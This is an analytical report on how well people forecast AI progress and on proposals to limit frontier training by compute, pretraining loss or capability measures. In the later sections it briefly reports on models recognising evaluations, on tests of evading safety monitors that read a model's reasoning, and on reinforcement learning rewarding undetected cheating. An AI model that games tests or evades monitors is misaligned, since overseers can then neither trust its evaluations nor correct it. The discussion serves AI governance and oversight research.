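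The website AI Digest collected 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results. In the table below, the error for a percentage is the ratio between the actual odds and the forecast odds. A score of 62% means odds of 1.6 to 1 and a score of 82% means 4.6 to 1, so the error between them is a factor of 2.8. The table uses odds because a difference in percentage points would understate misses near 100%. The last column shows how many of the participants' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

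| Question | Known at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | Intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03, too low | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.7, too high | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 2.8, too low | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8, too low | 86% |
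| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.03, too low | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9, too low | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 3.2, too high | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, the intervals contained the actual result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly the intended rate. Epoch later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the 81% figure may be slightly off. On Cybench, some participants had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might look dangerous.

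The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the record score rose from 2% to 24%. Epoch found that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, and the two errors mostly cancelled out.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own for a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since 2025. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. Models reached 94% by September, so his forecast was too low by a factor of 33 in odds.

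A straight extrapolation would not have settled the question, because the result depended on which late-2024 score it started from. The odds of a correct answer had risen 34-fold by the end of 2025 from the 2% record before o3, and another 34-fold rise would give 96% by the end of 2026. If the starting point was instead the 24% record just after o3, the odds had only about doubled, and a repeat of that rise would give 60%.

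Todd gives two reasons for his miss. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he often set his forecasts halfway between it and the slower one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The rest of the panel made similar errors. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above average, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which seemed on track in October.

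### Which skill comes next

Surveys of AI researchers provide a longer record, though they cover specific skills rather than scores. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked two surveys by Katja Grace that asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. The forecasts of the 352 researchers who answered in 2016 look good at first sight. By 2023, they had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only one result fell outside their 90% interval. The researchers expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judges that it did so that year.

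Grace surveyed researchers again in the summer of 2022. This time, AI reached nine milestones earlier than the researchers expected and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' intervals. AI had already reached some of them when the survey went out. ChatGPT reached five more about three months later, although the median forecasts for those were four to ten years.

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents report how hard a task sounds. They answer five to ten years for a medium-hard task whenever they are asked, which was about right in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date slipped by three years.

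The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. In both surveys, the video game Angry Birds was among the tasks they expected AI to master soonest, but AI still hadn't beaten the best human players when Alexander wrote. This is some of the most direct evidence that people can predict progress without knowing which skills it will bring.

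The 2016 survey's record was good at first but has also worsened. Its respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and respondents to the 2022 survey expected this in 2037. AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given that only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

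### Revenue and usefulness

Epoch's analysis quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. According to the analysis, the 2025 survey largely supports this, because participants predicted benchmark results well and real-world effects with mixed success. The analysis also notes that revenue may be a counterexample.

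Revenue seems a stronger counterexample than that, because it was the survey's only direct measure of usefulness and it grew faster than forecasters of either kind expected. The other real-world questions asked what worried Americans, who can worry little about a tool they find very useful, and whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. OpenAI raised all three ratings that it kept, including one for biological and similar weapons, which the median participant had given a 30% chance of being raised.

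Revenue has an advantage over test scores as a measure of usefulness, because a customer who keeps paying has judged that the model is worth its cost for some job, even if nobody has written a test for that job. But customers also pay for unsuccessful trials, and a price cut can lower revenue while making a model worth using for more jobs. Revenue beat some forecasts again in 2026. Superforecasters on the institute's panel had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd counts $100 billion by July. Other forecasts were too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion short of earlier projections.

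The 2025 revenue forecast missed partly because its starting point was out of date. The survey's starting total of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling the correct starting total would have given only $19 billion. On the common scale, this error was no larger than those on the worst benchmarks, but the participants' overconfidence stands out, since only 58% of their intervals contained the answer.

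Patel's remark holds up better for the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right. *The Wire* summarises a study in which programmers with coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review all of the code. These findings are compatible with fast revenue growth, since $100 billion is only about 0.1% of world output. Customers started paying for AI sooner than expected, but it has not yet replaced many of them. Most of the panel expected people to do 4% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

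### Forecasts that were too fast

The boldest public forecasts have mostly overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, and five of its 11 had been settled by September 2026. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 (the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton), write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei), be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk) and join the workforce as agents in 2025 (Sam Altman). The 20% success rate means little because the site selects loud predictions, which are often too bold. Still, the successful forecast was about a test, while three of the four failures were about AI doing people's work.

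Todd found company leaders' forecasts only slightly too optimistic. Something they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. He also thinks the especially aggressive *AI 2027* scenario was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. But even that scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

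Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated carbon capture, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Like data centres, capture plants take years to build and outsiders can count them, but their growth was still hard to predict because it depended on whether anyone would pay for them.

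### Comparing the errors

The table puts the main misses on the same scale as before, with odds for percentages and plain ratios for everything else.

| Forecast | Time ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | |
| Tournament superforecasters, cost of the largest run of 2024 | 2 years | about 4, too low |
| Cotra, cost of the largest run of 2025 | 5 years | 2, too high |
| Cotra, total gain in algorithmic efficiency | 5 years | about 65, too low |
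| **Test scores** | | |
| AI Digest survey, five benchmarks | 1 year | 1.03 to 2.8, mostly too low |
| Steinhardt's contest, MATH | 1 year | 6.7, too low |
| Todd, FrontierMath | 1 year | 33, too low |
| **Real-world effects** | | |
| AI Digest survey, revenue | 1 year | 1.9, too low |
| Expert panel, share of work tasks done with AI | under 1 year | 1.4, too low |

For one-year forecasts, this record doesn't support the claim that inputs are easier to predict than capabilities. Informed people forecast several scores about as accurately as anyone has forecast spending, and none of these groups made a one-year forecast of training compute. The nearest equivalent is Epoch's growth rate from 2024, which gave almost exactly the right compute for Grok 4 about a year later. That is more accurate than most of the score forecasts, but it is only one case.

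For forecasts of two years or more, there is some support for the claim that spending and chip prices are easier to predict than capabilities, if the forecaster follows the trend. The claim doesn't extend to algorithmic progress. Cotra's five-year forecasts of spending and chip prices were useful, and no forecast of a test score in this record held up for that long. The best capability forecasts to compare them with are the researchers' forecasts of milestones, which were sometimes wrong by decades. The tournament's figure for the most expensive run of 2030 was reached at least five years early, a larger miss in time than Todd's forecast that FrontierMath scores would reach 97% in 2030.

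Even this depends on very few input questions. About 32 superforecasters answered the tournament's input questions, and only five to nine AI specialists answered its questions about when advanced AI would arrive (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Outsiders also have to estimate what training runs cost, so some of the apparent forecasting error may come from those estimates. The AI Digest participants came mainly through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Forecasters with that outlook would naturally do well in years of fast progress.

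The score forecasts aren't independent either, because the same few models set the records on all the tests. One unexpectedly good model makes every forecast too low. Saturation, by contrast, can make a forecaster look skilled. All models combined had solved only 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, so anyone who guessed a little below that was bound to be close.

A fairer comparison would have the same people forecast inputs and skills for the same date in the same format. Carlini (2025) collected such forecasts from his readers, who gave 90% intervals for 2027 and 2030 on questions including the cost of training a model and AI's rank in programming contests. Their intervals were generally too narrow. On the programming question, the intervals overlapped so little that at most half can turn out to be right. Some readers were very confident that no training run would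 cost more than $1 billion. Training costs passed $1 billion in early 2026 if they have kept growing 3.5-fold a year since Grok 4.

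## Using compute and loss to set limits

Regulators can't list in advance which AI models will have dangerous skills. But they can attach duties to an amount of training compute, and a developer will know before a run starts whether it will exceed that amount. A developer can also forecast the loss before the run and measure it when pretraining ends, before post-training turns the base model into a product. Many countries similarly license young motorcyclists by engine power because officials can check it before anyone rides, even though power isn't the same as danger.

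Compute and loss are stand-ins for risk, so a limit on either can restrict models that pose little risk, which costs developers money and delays useful products. It can also miss a model with a dangerous skill, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Moving the limit reduces one of these errors but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better measure of risk.

### Compute thresholds in law

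The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that amount or learning that it will. It must also test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

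California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also cover frontier developers, according to METR.

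The 10²⁶ figure came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report larger training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, combined the figure with a cost threshold of $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the figure but requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The European Commission can change its own threshold without a new act of parliament.

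Both thresholds cover more models as compute gets cheaper. At the price per FLOP of GPT-4's training, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $30 million in 2023. If compute per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since, it now costs about $7 million. GPT-4 is above the European threshold, though newer models have long been more capable.

Better methods cause the opposite error. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a run of about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in March 2026 could match a run of 10²⁵ FLOP from March 2023. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI mostly assumed more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as developers were turning to reasoning.

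Both laws include post-training in the total, but that doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that a FLOP of one kind of training can add much more capability than a FLOP of another. In Epoch's earlier illustration, reinforcement learning let a model match one with ten times the pretraining. If the larger model took 10²⁶ FLOP, the smaller one's training would total only a little over 10²⁵.

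California's compute threshold already seems to miss important models. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. They therefore fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained any model above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks its Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded it.

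backslashN's main worry is international agreements that would rely on inspecting large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less compute than the negotiators assumed, somebody could train one on a cluster too small for inspectors to watch. Nesov's answer is that this depends on how much compute the dangerous skills need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10²⁶.

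Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users. But someone has to examine the model first, which loses much of the advantage of using compute, a number known in advance. California instead exempts companies with less revenue from the heaviest duties, but revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do.

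### Company rules for new tests

Developers have used compute to decide what to restrict and when to test. Their safety frameworks list capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, and set out how and when to look for them, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In early versions of these frameworks, OpenAI called for new tests after every twofold increase in effective compute and Anthropic after every fourfold increase, while Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

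If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency doubles every eight months, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year and takes about six months to increase fourfold. A rule that requires tests after each fourfold increase is much less prone to the errors of a fixed legal threshold, because it moves with the frontier and only subjects a harmless model to an extra round of tests.

However, developers usually estimate effective compute from loss, and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o. By that measure, effective compute had hardly grown, so the rule alone would not have required new tests of o3. Anthropic's 2024 policy dealt with this by also requiring tests after six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

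All three companies have since dropped the fixed multiples. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and Anthropic now publishes risk reports every few months. Dropping the multiples makes sense if effective compute has become too hard to define, but it leaves outsiders with less to check. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, an online lesson about the 2026 version, reports that SaferAI, a group that rates such policies, lowered Anthropic's rating from "moderate" to "weak". SaferAI did so partly because Anthropic had replaced quantitative thresholds with qualitative ones and removed its commitment to pause.

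### OpenAI's common limits

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in November 2026, he proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and the industry would then set the next limit. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

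He expects such monitoring to get worse, and models to get better at recognising tests, at around the same losses where new capabilities appear. This is the best argument for his proposal, because a limit on loss can be set without identifying the next dangerous skill. It assumes only that a much better predictor will probably have skills that nobody has tested for.

Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the publication and called loss "a natural metric to track and create limits around", according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, doubted that loss was exactly the right metric but thought it was much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Loss reflects improvements in data and algorithms, so a limit on it would cover some of the efficient models that fall below a compute threshold.

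The companies' losses aren't directly comparable, though. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a loss of 0.19 per character. If one averages four characters per token and the other three, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.57. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy.

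Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its loss on ordinary text is infinite, and it would comply with any limit on how low loss may go. A developer could also manipulate the loss more subtly, by making its model extremely wrong about one token in a thousand. If each of those tokens added 50 to the total loss, the average would rise by 0.05. A model at 0.66 would then appear to be at 0.71, above the 0.68 to 0.70 range that concerns Pachocki.

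Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model a little further to see whether its loss drops suddenly. They would have more trouble deciding whether an unusual training objective was a trick or a genuine improvement. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a developer sabotages it.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan replied in December that he supports sharing losses and working on common measures. He objects to a limit based on loss alone, mainly because reinforcement learning opens a gap between loss and capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his argument that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A cap at 0.89 would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and allowed its more capable o3.

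Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal, and "other measurements" could cover them. Kaplan's stronger point is that a developer who can't improve its base model would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards any output that scores well, including undetected cheating. The cap could therefore lead to smaller base models with heavier and possibly less safe post-training.

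Lorica notes that a cap would also give developers time to find better training methods. At the growth rates above, a developer that kept collecting chips and improving its methods during a one-year cap could increase its effective compute about 14-fold when the cap ended. Anyone who stole the methods could use them sooner. Larsen and colleagues share this concern and think post-training alone might turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. They still favour the cap, because it would be worthwhile unless the later burst of progress did more harm than the extra time did good.

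Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. He wants to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, from happening without human oversight. For the same purpose, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that includes embedded evaluators and a speed limit. Amodei has also proposed that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

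A capability score would have put o3 and GPT-4.5 in the right order. A limit based on it would produce fewer errors of both kinds than one based on loss, but developers can measure it only after building the model, when a thief could already steal it or employees could be using it. An average over many benchmarks can also miss one dangerous skill. In tests of evasion, a model might behave well because it recognises the test. METR researchers compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models can increasingly distinguish between the two kinds.

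The third measure can change very quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so an agreement based on it would need outside checks.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would prefer to limit research itself, because restricting only the finished models lets better methods accumulate. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into improving capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and they think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Setting the cap doesn't require knowing where a dangerous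 skill lies, but somebody has to decide which work counts as improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI.

### Setting a margin without knowing where the danger is

If people knew the loss at which a dangerous skill appears, a limit would need only a small margin for measurement error. When they don't know, the margin has to reflect how likely the skill is to appear before the next test and how bad it would be to miss it. Let K be the cost of holding back a harmless model, D the cost of letting a dangerous one through, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. Holding it back is the better choice if:

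p > K / (K + D)

If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should stop once p passes 5%.

Suppose testers don't find a particular dangerous skill in the current model and think it is equally likely to appear at any point in the next thousandfold increase in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The chance that it appears by the time effective compute has grown by a factor of r is then log₁₀(r)/3.

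| Increase before the next test | Chance that the skill appears | Time at 14-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 5% | 1.6 months |
| 2× | 10% | 3 months |
| 4× | 20% | 6 months |
| 10× | 33% | 10 months |

On these assumptions, the old fourfold rule allowed a one-in-five chance of a surprise between tests. If the skill hasn't appeared after one fourfold increase, the chance that it appears in the next rises to 25%, because less of the range remains. Spreading the same uncertainty over a millionfold range would halve the chances in the table, and nobody has the data to choose between the two ranges. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method can narrow the range for skills that have a test, but it gave at most about a fourfold lead in compute.

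The margin also has to cover improvements made after the limit is measured. If better post-training can be worth ten times the pretraining compute, as in Epoch's illustration, pretraining has to stop at a tenth of the compute at which the danger begins. Suppose the danger begins at a loss of 0.69 on OpenAI's code. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.15, the loss limit would be about 0.73 if the irreducible loss is 0.6, 0.77 if it is 0.5 and 0.85 if it is 0.3.

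GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, is already past two of those three limits, and OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, is almost at the third. A limit with enough margin to allow for how little we know is therefore close to the simple rule that Larsen and colleagues analysed, under which developers would train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. Lifting that rule would require evidence that going further was safe, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon know how to get such evidence.
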